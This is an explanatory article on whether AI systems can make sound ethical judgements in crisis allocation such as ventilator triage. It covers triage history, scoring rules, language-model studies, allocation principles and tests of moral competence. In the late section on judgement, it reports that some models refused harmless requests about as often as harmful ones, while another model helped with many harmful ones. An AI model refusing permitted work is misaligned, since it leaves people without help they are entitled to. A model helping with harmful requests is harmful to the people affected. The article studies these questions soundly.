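# Machine ethical judgement in crisis allocation decisions

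## Crisis allocation and the AI systems that could do it

Crisis allocation means deciding who gets something vital when there is not enough for everyone who needs it. For example, a hospital might have two free ventilators and four patients who cannot breathe well enough without one, and a doctor has a few minutes to choose. The patients differ in age, how ill they are, and their chances with and without a ventilator. The two who don't get one will probably die. Waiting for better information is usually a bad choice, because all four are getting worse.

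Software already plays a part in decisions like this. Hospitals rank patients with scoring rules and prediction models, and people describe their symptoms to chatbots to find out whether they need emergency care. In November 2026, a university team with drones and robot dogs won a US military competition in finding and assessing the wounded. People disagree about how much more of these decisions machines could take on, especially the ethical part.

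Doctors call this kind of sorting triage, from the French *trier*, to sort. Iserson and Moskop (2007), in *Triage in Medicine, Part I*, reserve the term for cases that meet three conditions. Resources must be at least somewhat scarce, but not absent. A health worker must assess each patient individually, usually in a brief examination. And the worker must follow an established plan instead of improvising. Writing and adopting that plan is a separate job, which Iserson and Moskop call triage planning. A written rule of this kind, adopted before the cases arrive, is a protocol. So a committee may have made part of the choice years before a doctor has to allocate two ventilators. A machine could in principle do either the planning or the triage itself. People also use the term more loosely, for instance when a coordinator with three rescue boats decides which street to send them to first.

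### From the sickest first to the most survivors

Military surgeons wrote the earliest formal triage rules. Dominique-Jean Larrey, Napoleon's chief surgeon, treated the most dangerously wounded first, regardless of rank. In 1846 the British naval surgeon John Wilson argued for deferring men whose wounds would probably kill them even with treatment. Under a surgical manual from the First World War, even an urgent, treatable case might have to wait if a dozen others could get care in the same time. Iserson and Moskop point out that under this last rule, some patients who could have lived die so that others survive.

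Hospitals make a similar shift when a disaster overwhelms them. Emergency planners in the United States distinguish three levels of care, which the physicians John Hick and Dan Hanfling summarised in the National Academies' *Rapid Expert Consultation on Crisis Standards of Care for the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020). Conventional care is everyday care. Contingency care begins when demand starts to exceed staff, equipment or drugs, and hospitals substitute and adapt in ways that still give patients equivalent care. California's *CA COVID 19 Crisis Care Guidelines* (2023) gives the example of replacing one antibiotic with another of the same class. Crisis care begins when equivalent care is no longer possible, and a health system's rules for that situation are its crisis standards of care. The three levels form a continuum, whereas planners used to think of a hospital as either in a surge or not,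 as Hanfling told a workshop whose proceedings were published as the National Academies' *Crisis Standards of Care* (2021).

In a crisis, the aim shifts from doing the best for each patient to getting the best result for the whole group, which planners usually take to mean saving the most lives. Harvey Fineberg, who chaired the committee behind the 2020 consultation, explained why in his covering letter. When there is enough for everyone, doing the best for each patient also does the best for the group, because the group's outcome is the sum of the individual ones. This stops being true when there are two ventilators for four patients, because giving one to a patient means another goes without.

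Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, reduce the shift to one ventilator and two patients. Each patient has some chance of surviving without the machine, and the machine multiplies that chance by a fixed factor. Suppose the weaker patient's chance is 30%, the stronger patient's is 50%, and the factor is 1.6. The ventilator would lift the weaker patient to 48% or the stronger one to 80%. A doctor who wants to help whoever is worst off gives it to the weaker patient. A doctor who wants the most survivors gives it to the stronger one, because the expected number of survivors is then 1.10 instead of 0.98. Medicine leans towards the worst off in normal times and towards the larger number in a crisis. (Other principles compete with both, an equal chance for everyone among them.)

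The new aim overrides some of medicine's usual values. Triage officers categorize patients without asking for their consent, as Moskop and Iserson observed in *Triage in Medicine, Part II* (2007), and a doctor working under a triage system cannot promise unqualified loyalty to any one patient. Partly for this reason, Hick and Hanfling recommended keeping triage separate from bedside care, so that those providing the care can keep acting for their own patients.

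### How a crisis differs from ordinary rationing

Health systems also ration in ordinary times. A legislature that sets a budget for dialysis, or a hospital that keeps a waiting list for hip replacements, gives some people less than they need. But the legislature has months to decide, can commission studies and can correct the budget the next year. In a crisis, decision-makers may have only minutes and poor information. Moskop and Iserson describe disasters as unfamiliar, chaotic and hard to gather information in, and the World Medical Association, in a statement on medical ethics (WMA (2023)), lists urgency, uncertainty and rapidly escalating demands as frequent features of a public health emergency. The loss is often a death, which no later revision can reverse, and the person who dies is identifiable. Nobody can tell who died because of a smaller dialysis budget, but the family of a patient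 who died without a ventilator may know who got it instead.

Emergency departments do triage every day without being in a crisis in this sense. Nurses see the most urgent cases first and the others wait, but there are enough resources to treat everyone eventually. Much of the research on AI triage comes from this milder setting, so applying its results to real shortages requires some care.

Because there is so little time in a crisis, people often write the rules beforehand. Hick and Hanfling urged governments and hospitals to consider their criteria early and publish them, so that the public could comment and planners could revise. But planners who write a protocol early cannot know which disease it will be used for. Many crisis guidelines suggested that patients who scored 6 or more on SOFA, a standard scale of organ failure, were unlikely to survive. In *SOFA score performs worse than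 age for predicting mortality*, only 33% of the COVID-19 patients with such scores died.

### Estimating and weighing

Every allocation decision has two parts. The factual part is estimating what will probably happen to each person with and without the resource. The ethical part is weighing, which means deciding how much each consideration should count against the others. In the example with one ventilator, the 30%, 48%, 50% and 80% are estimates, and they don't settle whether to prefer the larger total or the better chance for the weaker patient.

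*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for a simpler decision, whether to send a patient to an emergency department. Let *p* be the probability that the patient needs emergency care, *M* how bad it is to miss a real emergency, and *U* how bad an unnecessary visit is. Sending the patient is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *U*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *U* / (*U* + *M*). If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the threshold is 1 in 11, and a patient with a 10% chance of needing emergency care should go. If an unnecessary visit is ten times as bad as a missed emergency, the threshold is 10 in 11. Two doctors who agree on *p* can therefore still disagree about whether to send the patient, because they weigh the two errors differently.

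Weighing is harder in a shortage because giving one patient a ventilator may mean that another dies. A single ratio between two kinds of error cannot determine, for example, whether the years a patient has left should count.

A wartime case that Iserson and Moskop retell shows how much the weighing alone can change a decision. When the first small shipment of penicillin reached North Africa in 1943, American military physicians gave it to soldiers with gonorrhoea, who could return to duty, rather than to soldiers with infected wounds. The physicians could have understood perfectly well what penicillin does for a wound and still made this choice, because they were judging by how many soldiers would be fit to fight.

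Estimating and weighing are not always easy to separate, because choosing what to estimate already involves some weighing. In *Ethics guidelines on COVID-19 triage* (2020), Joebges and Biller-Andorno compared six European guidelines and found that prognosis was central to all of them. But the Swiss and Austrian guidelines counted only short-term survival, while the German and Italian ones left room for longer-term prospects. The distinction is still useful because errors in estimating and weighing are detected differently. If doctors follow enough patients, they can detect bad estimates by comparing predicted and actual deaths. That comparison can't reveal bad weighing, because a protocol could predict every death correctly and still give the ventilators to the wrong people.

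### Four kinds of system

The simplest system is a fixed points score. The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), the basis of most American crisis protocols, adds up points for how badly a patient's organs are failing. New York State's ventilator guidelines sort the totals into three bands: 7 or less, 8 to 11, and 12 or more. A computer or a nurse can calculate the score, which is meant to estimate a patient's chance of survival but does so badly. Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, tested it on the records of 7,660 critically ill patients at 22 hospitals, none of which had switched to crisis standards. They measured how often a patient who died had a worse score than a patient who survived, a figure known as the AUC. The New York bands had an AUC of 0.51 in the hospitals held back for validation, where chance would give 0.5.

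People do the weighing in such a score when they draw the bands and decide what to leave out. Many US states removed age from their protocols after guidance from the federal Office for Civil Rights. In the same hospitals, 31% of patients over 80 died, compared with the 14% that SOFA alone predicted, while 5% of patients under 40 died, compared with a predicted 13%. Hermsen and colleagues want to restore age to the protocols. Someone who thinks a fair rule must not count age against a patient could accept all of their figures and still oppose this.

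A predictive model also produces a number, but it learns from past records which signs go with which outcomes, whereas people set a score's points by hand. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviews 27 studies of digital triage. Four of them tested such models on adults in emergency departments, and together gave a pooled AUC of 0.874 for predicting critical illness or deterioration. This is much better than SOFA's figure, but the two are not directly comparable, because patients who are all critically ill are harder to tell apart than the mix of patients who walk into an emergency department. Ashour and El-Banna also warn that ranking patients well does not establish that their outcomes improve. The model only estimates risk, so someone must decide how high the risk has to be before staff act on it. In the review's illustrative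 projections, AI triage would lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits, and 45 to 120 more false alarms. Whether the reduction in missed illnesses justifies the extra false alarms is a matter of judgement, and the answer may differ between a crowded hospital and a quiet one.

A doctor can describe patients to a language model, an AI system that is trained on text, answers questions and can act through software tools, and ask it whom to treat. The answer combines both parts of the decision. Yamin and colleagues separated them by giving 1,248 variants of physician-written cases to 18 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care in one query and for a recommendation in another, then used both answers to calculate the ratio of *M* to *U* that best explained each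 model's recommendations. The models estimated the probabilities well, with AUCs from 0.95 to 0.99 on the clear-cut cases. The ratios, which nobody had specified, varied considerably between models and even between settings of one model. An earlier test had found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer service, caught only about 48% of true emergencies. Yamin and colleagues attribute much of that failure, though not all, to an implicit preference against unnecessary referrals. When they stated a ratio in the prompt, the more capable models moved towards it, some only part of the way.

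In these referrals, no second patient was competing for the place. But disaster medicine has begun to use similar technology. At a joint exercise in Laos in September 2026, Chinese medical units brought a train whose software uses large AI models to recommend how to triage and treat casualties, according to *AI-powered medical train debuts at China-Laos joint humanitarian rescue exercise* (2026), a report in the state-run newspaper Global Times.

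An agent carries out the decision itself. It could dispatch the ambulance or reassign the ventilator without waiting for a person to agree. RoboScout, the University of Maryland system that won the November competition, assesses and prioritises patients but leaves medics to choose whom to treat. *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous* (Tucker, 2026) describes a rehearsal with a staged 13-vehicle pile-up and two dozen victims. Two drones and three robot dogs had ten minutes before the medics went in. The dogs found people, spoke to them and measured their pulse and breathing. Coloured pins then appeared on the medics' tablets, red for high need, yellow for lower need and black for dead. *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the software also calculates an evacuation priority for each patient from statistics of real trauma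 cases, and that human operators steered by hand for almost 40% of each run in the final. The pins can still affect who gets treated, because a medic in a hurry goes to the red ones and a living person wrongly marked black may get no care.

Military researchers have come closer to letting an AI weigh one patient's claim against another's. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes trials in October 2025 by Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which also ran the competition that RoboScout won. The researchers used simulated mass-casualty scenes with no "correct" answer, where a medic might have to choose between an injured attacker and the victim. They first measured each medic's priorities. Then they presented decisions attributed to a lead medic and asked whether the participant would trust that medic enough to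 delegate. The lead medic was in fact an AI whose priorities either matched the participant's or clashed with them, and participants learned only afterwards that it was an AI.

With a points score or a predictive model, people still do the weighing when they draw the bands or set the threshold. With a language model or an agent, the machine can end up doing it, sometimes without anyone having decided that it should. Whether a machine can weigh soundly is separate from whether it estimates well, and depends on what "soundly" requires. Agreement with a known right answer cannot be the general test, since informed people disagree about many of the cases. A more modest standard would require the system to identify the ethically relevant features and ignore the rest, weight those features in a way that someone could defend to the patients who lose, and treat like cases alike, even in an emergency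 that nobody foresaw. Some would add that the system must decide for the reasons that make the decision right. Others think that reliably acceptable decisions are enough, however the machine reaches them. Good decisions alone would not settle who has the authority to put such a system in charge.

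## What makes a priority decision sound

Suppose the doctor with two ventilators and four patients has good estimates of each patient's chance of survival with and without a ventilator, and of how many years the patient would probably live after recovering. The figures here are invented, and the last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Patient | Survival with ventilator | Survival without | Years left if the patient survives | Added chance of survival | Added life-years |
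|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 20% | 55 | 0.40 | 22 |
| Ben | 80% | 25% | 12 | 0.55 | 6.6 |
| Chloe | 50% | 5% | 35 | 0.45 | 15.75 |
| Dev | 90% | 60% | 20 | 0.30 | 6 |

A ventilator raises Ana's chance from 0.20 to 0.60, which is a gain of 0.40. Multiplying by her 55 years gives 22 expected life-years.

Treating Ben and Chloe saves the most expected lives, 0.55 + 0.45 = 1.00. Dev and Ben are the most likely to survive on a ventilator, but treating them gains only 0.30 + 0.55 = 0.85, because Dev would probably live anyway. The doctor could expect to save as many people as that by drawing lots, since each patient would have an even chance of a ventilator and half of 0.40 + 0.55 + 0.45 + 0.30 is also 0.85. If she wants the most added life-years, she should treat Ana and Chloe, who gain 22 + 15.75 = 37.75 between them, compared with 22.35 for Ben and Chloe.

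Chloe gets a ventilator whether the aim is to save the most lives or the most life-years, so the choice is between Ana and Ben. Choosing Ben over Ana adds 0.15 expected lives but loses 15.4 expected life-years. Better estimates might remove this conflict. For example, if Ben's chance without a ventilator turned out to be 45%, his gain from one would fall to 0.35, and Ana and Chloe would be the best choice under both aims. But if the figures in the table are right, the doctor can't use further medical facts to determine how many life-years are worth 0.15 of a life. For that she needs an allocation principle, meaning a reason for ranking claimants.

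### The principles and the objections to them

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, assess eight such principles. They call a principle insufficient if it leaves out something that matters, and flawed if it counts something irrelevant. An insufficient principle can still be useful when combined with others, but a flawed one will distort any system that includes it.

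Saving the most lives seems to be the principle that needs the least defence, because it counts every life and doesn't require anyone to judge whose life is better. The philosopher John Taurek rejected it in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He imagined having enough of a drug to save either David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who need a fifth each. Taurek would flip a coin, because none of the five stands to lose more than David does, and nobody suffers the five losses added together. The philosopher Sanders explains that the coin stands for any procedure that acknowledges each person's equal potential loss, and that the reasoning would be the same for one person against ten billion.

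Taurek also considered a bystander who can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. He argued that the arm's owner would be permitted to save the arm if the choice were his, and that the bystander ought to do whatever the owner ought to do, so the bystander has no duty to save the life instead. In *Innumerate ethics*, Parfit (1978) replied that the owner may have a special permission because the arm is his, but a bystander would lose nothing by saving the life. Parfit also used Taurek's appeal to equality against him. If each person counts equally, each of the five adds a claim as strong as David's, so five count for more than one. A coin toss would give David the same chance if four of the five had never been there.

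In *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, Lawlor thinks numbers can matter without settling everything, so people need not choose between always saving the greater number and ignoring numbers altogether. One compromise would be a weighted lottery. In Taurek's example, a drug can save either David, who needs all of it, or five others, who need a fifth each, and the lottery would give David one chance in six. Hospitals can face similar choices, for instance when one patient would need a ventilator for three weeks and three others would need it for a week each.

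A more common complaint about counting lives is that it ignores how much life each person stands to lose. Persad and colleagues ask whether to save one 20-year-old who would live another 60 years or three 70-year-olds who would live another 10 each. Counting life-years favours the 20-year-old, by 60 to 30. But it also treats an extra year for someone who has lived 80 years as equal to an extra year for someone who has lived 20, and it disadvantages people whose illness or disability shortens their life expectancy.

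Others would start with whoever is worst off. This can mean the sickest patients, here Chloe and Ana, whose chances of surviving without a ventilator are 5% and 20%. Many people feel strongly that they should save someone who is about to die, but treatment may barely help the sickest patient. Persad and colleagues call the principle inherently flawed when a shortage lasts. Someone with a slowly failing liver may be healthier today than the patient who gets the transplant, but worse off next year when there is no liver left.

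On another reading, the worst off are the young, who will have had the least life if they die now. Favouring them differs from favouring a race or a sex, because everyone who lives long enough passes through every age. But a strict youngest-first rule would put a two-month-old ahead of a 20-year-old, who has plans and relationships under way. Persad and colleagues consider the 20-year-old's death worse.

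A lottery gives everyone the same chance. It is quick, needs almost no information and is hard to corrupt. But it is as likely to save someone who will live four more months as someone who will live 40 more years. First come, first served spares doctors from taking a ventilator away from a patient who is already using it. It favours people who are rich, well informed or live near a hospital, though it can look like a natural lottery. Emanuel, Persad and colleagues (2020) add in *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19* that during an epidemic it can penalise people who fell ill late because they had followed public health advice.

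The last two principles concern what people do for others. Emanuel and colleagues would give front-line health workers priority because they can save other patients, not because they are worthier. But a nurse ill enough to need a ventilator may not be back at work before the crisis ends. The principle of desert gives priority for what someone has already done. Persad and colleagues call it reciprocity and accept it in a few cases, such as people who once donated an organ. Applied more widely, it requires intrusive inquiries into how people have lived, and the inquirers may reward their own way of life. In the 1960s, a Seattle committee that rationed dialysis favoured parents and churchgoers, and a critic objected that a nonconformist like Henry David Thoreau would have fared badly there.

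Since each principle leaves something out, Persad and colleagues combine several. Their "complete lives" system gives priority to younger people who have not yet lived a full life, and also takes account of prognosis, the number of lives saved, lotteries and usefulness. In 2020, with little time or information during the pandemic, Emanuel and colleagues put the number of survivors first. They would compare length of life only between patients with similar chances of survival, and draw lots between patients with similar prognoses. They also rank people who need treatment to recover above those who will probably recover without it, which counts against Dev. Applied to gains in survival, their approach favours Ben and Chloe, but the result depends on which gains the committee regards as similar. If it regarded 0.40 and 0.45 as similar, it would then compare length of life, and Ana would take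 Chloe's place.

Official guidance seldom tells doctors what to do when the criteria for priority conflict. In *Ethical Guidance for Hard Decisions*, Aquino, Rogers and colleagues (2021) examined 21 COVID-19 guidelines from 13 countries, excluding the United States, and found little or no guidance on this. Thirteen of the guidelines expressly aimed at the greatest benefit for the greatest number, and all of them drew on other ethical ideas too.

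### Testing protocols on patients' records

Nobody can ethically run a trial in which hospitals withhold ventilators under different rules, so researchers simulate shortages using the records of patients who received one. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) used 3,707 admissions to a hospital system in Rochester, New York, between April 2020 and May 2021. The researchers drew patients in groups of 20, paired them at random, and used each protocol to choose which patient in a pair got the only ventilator. They used the recorded outcome for the patient who got it and assumed that the other died.

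They compared a lottery with five other protocols: ten-year age bands, the SOFA organ-failure score alone, New York's three SOFA bands, Maryland's combination of SOFA and serious long-term illness, and a Colorado protocol that also counted age. The table shows the gains over the lottery per 1,000 patients when there is one ventilator for every two patients.

| Protocol | Extra lives saved | Extra life-years saved |
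|---|---|---|
| Age bands | 29.1 | 3,419 |
| Colorado | 26.3 | 2,681 |
| SOFA alone | 16.6 | 842 |
| New York | 13.1 | 409 |
| Maryland | 8.5 | 423 |

These gains are small next to the harm from the shortage. With enough ventilators, 72.6% of the patients survived. With half as many, 36.3% survived when ventilators were allocated by lottery and 39.2% when they were allocated by age band. When there were nine ventilators for every ten patients, age bands saved about 5 more lives per 1,000 than a lottery. Herington and colleagues suggest that in mild shortages, simplicity, transparency and public acceptance may matter more than the difference in survival.

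Protocols that saved more lives generally also saved more life-years. Older patients died more often and had fewer years left, so favouring younger patients served both aims. A health system choosing between these protocols may therefore not face the conflict between Ana and Ben, but a doctor can still meet a patient like Ben, who has few years left and much to gain.

The simulation also could not detect that choosing Dev is a mistake, because it assumes that everyone without a ventilator dies. Under that assumption, Dev's gain is 0.90 instead of 0.30, and the patients most likely to survive on a ventilator are always the ones who gain most from it. The assumption is hard to avoid because every patient in the records had a ventilator, so nobody knows who would have lived without one.

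Herington and colleagues also left out reassessment, although most protocols let doctors withdraw a ventilator from a patient who isn't improving. *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that includes it and uses the records of 2,365 patients on ventilators in a New York City hospital system in spring 2020. Rationing begins when patients are using 250 of the system's 263 pre-pandemic ventilators, and the simulation then runs day by day. Walsh and colleagues ran each of eight strategies 10,000 times: a lottery, first come first served, two versions of New York's guidelines, and protocols from Maryland, Pennsylvania, the University of California and Saskatchewan. As a check, they also ran versions in which only 70% or 90% of the real-life survivors who lost a ventilator in the simulation would have died. The paper presents the method and leaves the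 survival and equity results for a separate paper, so it doesn't show which strategy does best.

Turning the protocols into code shows how much they differ. Pennsylvania's raises a patient's priority by subtracting one point for essential workers and another for people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods. Saskatchewan's considers occupation only to break ties, after pregnancy and before age. Even the lottery required a choice about how often to draw. Walsh and colleagues draw again every day, so a patient who needs a ventilator for ten days of shortage has to win ten times.

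### The 2026 critical care guidelines

The Society of Critical Care Medicine, a professional body for intensive care, tried to base its advice on evidence instead of expert opinion. Its panel of 21 included doctors, nurses, ethicists, lawyers and representatives of patients and families. *Guidelines for the Allocation of Critical Care Resources to Adults* (Nates, Sicoutris and Jayaprakash, 2026) reports one recommendation, which is to involve palliative care early for patients at high risk of dying, in order to shorten stays. The recommendation is conditional, and the panel rated the certainty of the evidence for it as very low.

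The panel found too little evidence to recommend for or against formal triage tools in hospitals short of intensive care beds, or to say whether clinicians' judgement is better than order of arrival. It also found too little evidence to make recommendations on transferring patients to other hospitals, setting aside extra areas for them, or who should staff those areas. Triage tools may still work, but anyone who proposes a new one, with or without AI, cannot assume that the existing ones save lives.

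### Values inside the estimates

American protocols, like the European guidelines, differ on which outcome to estimate, and better evidence would not settle the question. The goal of New York's guidelines is survival until the patient leaves hospital. Maryland's also give lower priority to patients who will probably die within a year. A model that accurately predicts survival to discharge would not show the doctor that Ana has 55 years ahead of her and Ben has 12. Aquino and colleagues criticise guidelines for a "naïve objectivism" that treats medical criteria as if they were free of such choices.

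Technical details can involve ethical choices too. New York draws lots within each of its three bands, while the version that Herington and colleagues call pure SOFA uses all 23 scores in their data. The finer ranking saved about 3 more lives per 1,000. Wider bands treat patients with similar conditions alike, so choosing the number of bands means deciding how many lives to give up for that kind of equality. Both research teams also followed common practice and counted missing test results as normal, so a patient who hasn't been tested may look healthier than she is and move up the ranking.

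The evidence on SOFA and race is mixed. Colorado changed its version of the score in 2021 because of concern that one component, creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, was racially biased. Someone with long-standing kidney disease can score badly on it without being in more immediate danger. In earlier simulations, SOFA-based protocols disadvantaged Black patients. In Rochester, however, white patients had slightly higher scores on average (3.69, against 3.46 for Black and 3.14 for Hispanic patients), and allocating by SOFA alone gave ventilators to Black and Hispanic patients a little more often. Herington and colleagues suspect this reflects which patients go to which of the region's two hospital systems. If they are right, a hospital can't rely on results from elsewhere to judge whether a score is biased.

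People can disagree about what is fair even when they know how a rule affects each group. Compared with a lottery, New York's bands saved a similar number of extra lives in each group: 16.1 per 1,000 Black patients, 11.0 per 1,000 Hispanic patients and 13.5 per 1,000 white patients. Age bands saved 101.6, 144.2 and 4.4, partly because the Black and Hispanic patients were younger. Herington and colleagues describe choosing New York's rule over age bands as levelling down, which means achieving equality mainly by making some people worse off. But the choice also benefits white patients, saving about 9 more per 1,000 than age bands do.

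### Whether a crisis changes the right answer

A crisis can change the right decision without changing the principle behind it. For example, a doctor who always aims to save the most patients has to choose between them only when ventilators run short. Some people make the stronger claim that the worst off should count for less in a crisis. Echenique and colleagues show that this claim is harder to state consistently than it looks.

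In their example with one ventilator, helping the stronger patient leaves the two patients with chances of 30% and 80%, an average of 55%, and helping the weaker one leaves them with 48% and 50%. Suppose a society is in crisis when its welfare is below 50%, and it measures welfare by the average chance in a crisis and by the worst-off person's chance in normal times. Whichever situation a doctor assumes, the result contradicts the assumption. A doctor who assumes a crisis will help the stronger patient, but welfare is then 55%, which is not a crisis. A doctor who assumes normal times will help the weaker patient, but welfare is then 48%, which is a crisis.

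Echenique and colleagues replace the sudden switch with a gradual one. Let *a* be the average chance of survival, *m* the worst-off person's chance and *v* overall welfare. In the simplest version of their model,

*v* = (1 − *v*) × *a* + *v* × *m*.

The higher welfare is, the more the worst-off person counts. Because *v* is on both sides of the equation, it has to be consistent with the weights it determines, and solving for it gives *v* = *a* / (1 + *a* − *m*). Helping the stronger patient yields 0.55 / 1.25 = 0.44. Helping the weaker one yields 0.49 / 1.01, or about 0.485, so the weaker patient should get the ventilator. If every chance were a tenth as large, helping the stronger patient would yield about 0.054 and helping the weaker one about 0.049, so the stronger patient should get it.

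A larger population has a similar tipping point. In one illustration, weak patients have a 10% chance of survival and strong patients 50%, and a ventilator doubles the chance for either group. With enough ventilators for half the patients, the model favours the weak when they make up less than about 19% of the total, and the strong when the weak make up more than that.

Echenique and colleagues prove that it is also coherent for a society to give the worst off more weight as conditions deteriorate, for example by vaccinating the most vulnerable people first while immunity is low. Coherence alone therefore can't show that a crisis justifies caring less about the worst off.

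The public does not clearly favour giving cost-effectiveness more weight in a crisis. Strand, Gustavsson and Tinghög (2025), in *Do Moral Views Change during a Crisis?*, asked 1,404 people in Britain to rate three principles from Swedish health policy on a scale from 1 to 7: equal human dignity, giving resources according to need, and cost-effectiveness. Half first read that a natural catastrophe had left the health system unable to treat everyone. The researchers expected this to raise support for cost-effectiveness, but that support fell slightly, as did support for dignity. Support for need rose. The crisis scenario explained less than 1% of the variation in any rating. Both groups rated dignity highest, need second and cost-effectiveness lowest.

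Wording mattered more, explaining 4% to 5% of the variation for need and cost-effectiveness. People liked "according to needs" better than a version that said to give more to those with the most severe illnesses and worst quality of life. Strand and colleagues used a short hypothetical scenario and didn't ask anyone to choose between patients, so people in a real shortage might respond differently. Still, planners who cite public support for a principle should check how the question described it.

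### A standard that allows for disagreement

*Beyond Individual Triage*, which discusses how to divide ventilators between regions, gives saving the most lives some precedence but allows reasonable disagreement about its exact weight. A workable standard for choosing between Ana and Ben must allow similar disagreement. It has four conditions: a reasonable principle or combination of principles supports the decision, whoever decides treats like cases alike, the estimates are good, and someone can justify the result to the people who lose.

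Treating Ben and Chloe meets the first condition, as does treating Ana and Chloe. A lottery also meets it for anyone who accepts Taurek's argument. Treating Dev and Ben because they have the best chances on a ventilator does not meet it. That choice saves no more lives than a lottery, adds half as many life-years (12.6 against 25.2) and passes over the two sickest patients. The doctor would need another reason, such as that both are nurses whom the hospital will soon need back.

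Checking the second condition requires comparing more than one decision. Suppose a doctor chooses Ben over Ana on Monday to save more lives, and on Tuesday chooses a patient just like Ana over one just like Ben to save more life-years. She could defend either choice, but she has treated one of the four patients unfairly unless something relevant changed overnight. A protocol helps because it commits her to one principle in advance. The same test applies to a language model, whichever principle its decisions tend to follow.

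Good estimates include the chance of survival without the resource, which exposes the mistake about Dev. They also predict a deliberately chosen outcome and remain accurate for the patients the hospital applies them to.

Decision-makers can justify a decision to the people who lose out even if those people still disagree with it. Suppose Ana and Ben both need a ventilator and Ben gets it. The doctor can tell Ana's family that it raised his chance of survival by 55 percentage points and would have raised hers by 40, and that the same rule would have favoured her if the figures had been reversed. The family may reply that Ana had far more years of life to lose, but they know the reason they are disputing. If the doctor can say only that Ana's score was worse, they can fairly ask why that score should decide.

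## What ethical judgement consists of and how it is tested

The doctor choosing between Ana and Ben had a table of the relevant figures. On a real ward, she would first have to work out which facts were relevant. That is also part of ethical judgement, and a system that makes good decisions from a table might still be bad at identifying the facts that belong in it.

### One case in five steps

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) divide ethical judgement into five tasks: noticing which features of a situation matter, saying why each one matters, weighing them, reaching a verdict, and recognising when information is missing. In one of the dilemmas they gave language models, Andriy, a doctor in a war-torn country, has enough medicine to save one of two critically ill patients, a young child and an elderly person. The text of the dilemma already mentions that the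 child has a longer life ahead and that the elderly patient may have family to support.

A doctor on the ward would not get such a summary. Suppose it is eleven at night. The child's father is shouting at the nurses. The other patient, a man of 75 in an expensive coat, has been waiting since noon, and his daughter says he is raising three grandchildren. A whiteboard lists a supply convoy due at six in the morning. Without the medicine, the child will probably die before the convoy arrives, but the man will probably live until then.

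Andriy first has to notice what matters, an ability philosophers call moral sensitivity. The patients' ages, the grandchildren and each patient's chance of lasting the night matter, but the coat and the shouting don't. People disagree about whether it matters that the man came first, since some accept first come, first served. The convoy is easy to overlook because it looks like a matter for the storeroom.

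Next he has to work out which choice each fact supports. The grandchildren are a reason to treat the man, because they would lose their carer if he died. The convoy is a reason to treat the child now, but only because the man might last until morning. If the convoy brings more medicine, treating the child first could save both patients, whereas treating the man first would probably save only him.

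Andriy then has to weigh the reasons. This step comes later here than in Kilov and colleagues' account, where it is second, because it is hard to weigh a fact without knowing which way it counts. If the convoy is bringing the medicine, the chance of saving both patients is a strong reason to start with the child. If it isn't, one of them will die, and Andriy must weigh the extra decades the child could live against the man's grandchildren's need for him. His verdict has to follow from those weights. For example, he might decide to treat the child now and the man at six.

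He also has to recognise that he doesn't know what the convoy is carrying. He could radio the driver, but that takes time, and the answer is useful only if it could change his decision. He needn't ask if he would treat the child in any case, but he should ask if he would otherwise put the grandchildren's needs first.

### Opinion, rules and blame

A system could give the same verdict without taking any of these steps. If most people would save the child, a system that predicts popular opinion would also choose the child, whether or not it had registered the convoy. Kilov and colleagues compare this with a program that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. The program would reproduce people's mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and might be unable to do mathematics itself. Popular opinion also depends on the wording of the question,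 as Strand and colleagues found when they asked the British public about health priorities.

Following a protocol also differs from ethical judgement, because the people who wrote the protocol decided in advance what matters and how to weigh it. They may not have foreseen a particular situation, such as a convoy that arrives at six. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (July 2026), the philosopher Seth Lazar argued that any list of rules for a general-purpose AI agent will be incomplete and ambiguous, so the agent needs judgement to apply it.

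Judgement includes recognising when a rule doesn't deserve obedience. Lazar's group tested this by asking models to help users get round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, with control cases in which refusal would be justified. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition. xAI's Grok helped with most of the harmless requests but also with many of the harmful ones. Claude and Gemini were better at distinguishing requests they should help with from those they should refuse.

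None of this requires the system to be a moral agent whom people can blame. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar explain that when they say a model ought to do something, they mean that a failure to do it could justify blaming its user or developer. Some people reserve "moral competence" for agents with motives, responsibility and concern for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that current language models lack competence in that strong sense. Researchers try to test for competence in a weaker sense, which concerns only how a system arrives at its answers.

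### Performance and competence

In February 2026, Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in Nature for testing machine ethical judgement. It rests on a distinction between moral performance, which is giving morally acceptable answers, and moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them acceptable. May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, explained the distinction to his university's news service, UAB Reporter (2026). Many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to a human's, even to that of the New York Times's ethics columnist, but May regards this as evidence of performance only.

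Suppose two models both tell Andriy to treat the child. One has taken account of the convoy, and the other favours children whenever they appear. Their answers are identical, so this case can't distinguish them. Now change the facts so that the child can wait until morning and the man can't. The first model has good reason to switch, while the second will still choose the child and may lose a patient it could have saved. Haas and colleagues think that proof of competence would probably be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably on a large scale, for example if it had to allocate organs for transplant. (Others would settle for reliable performance, whatever produces it.)

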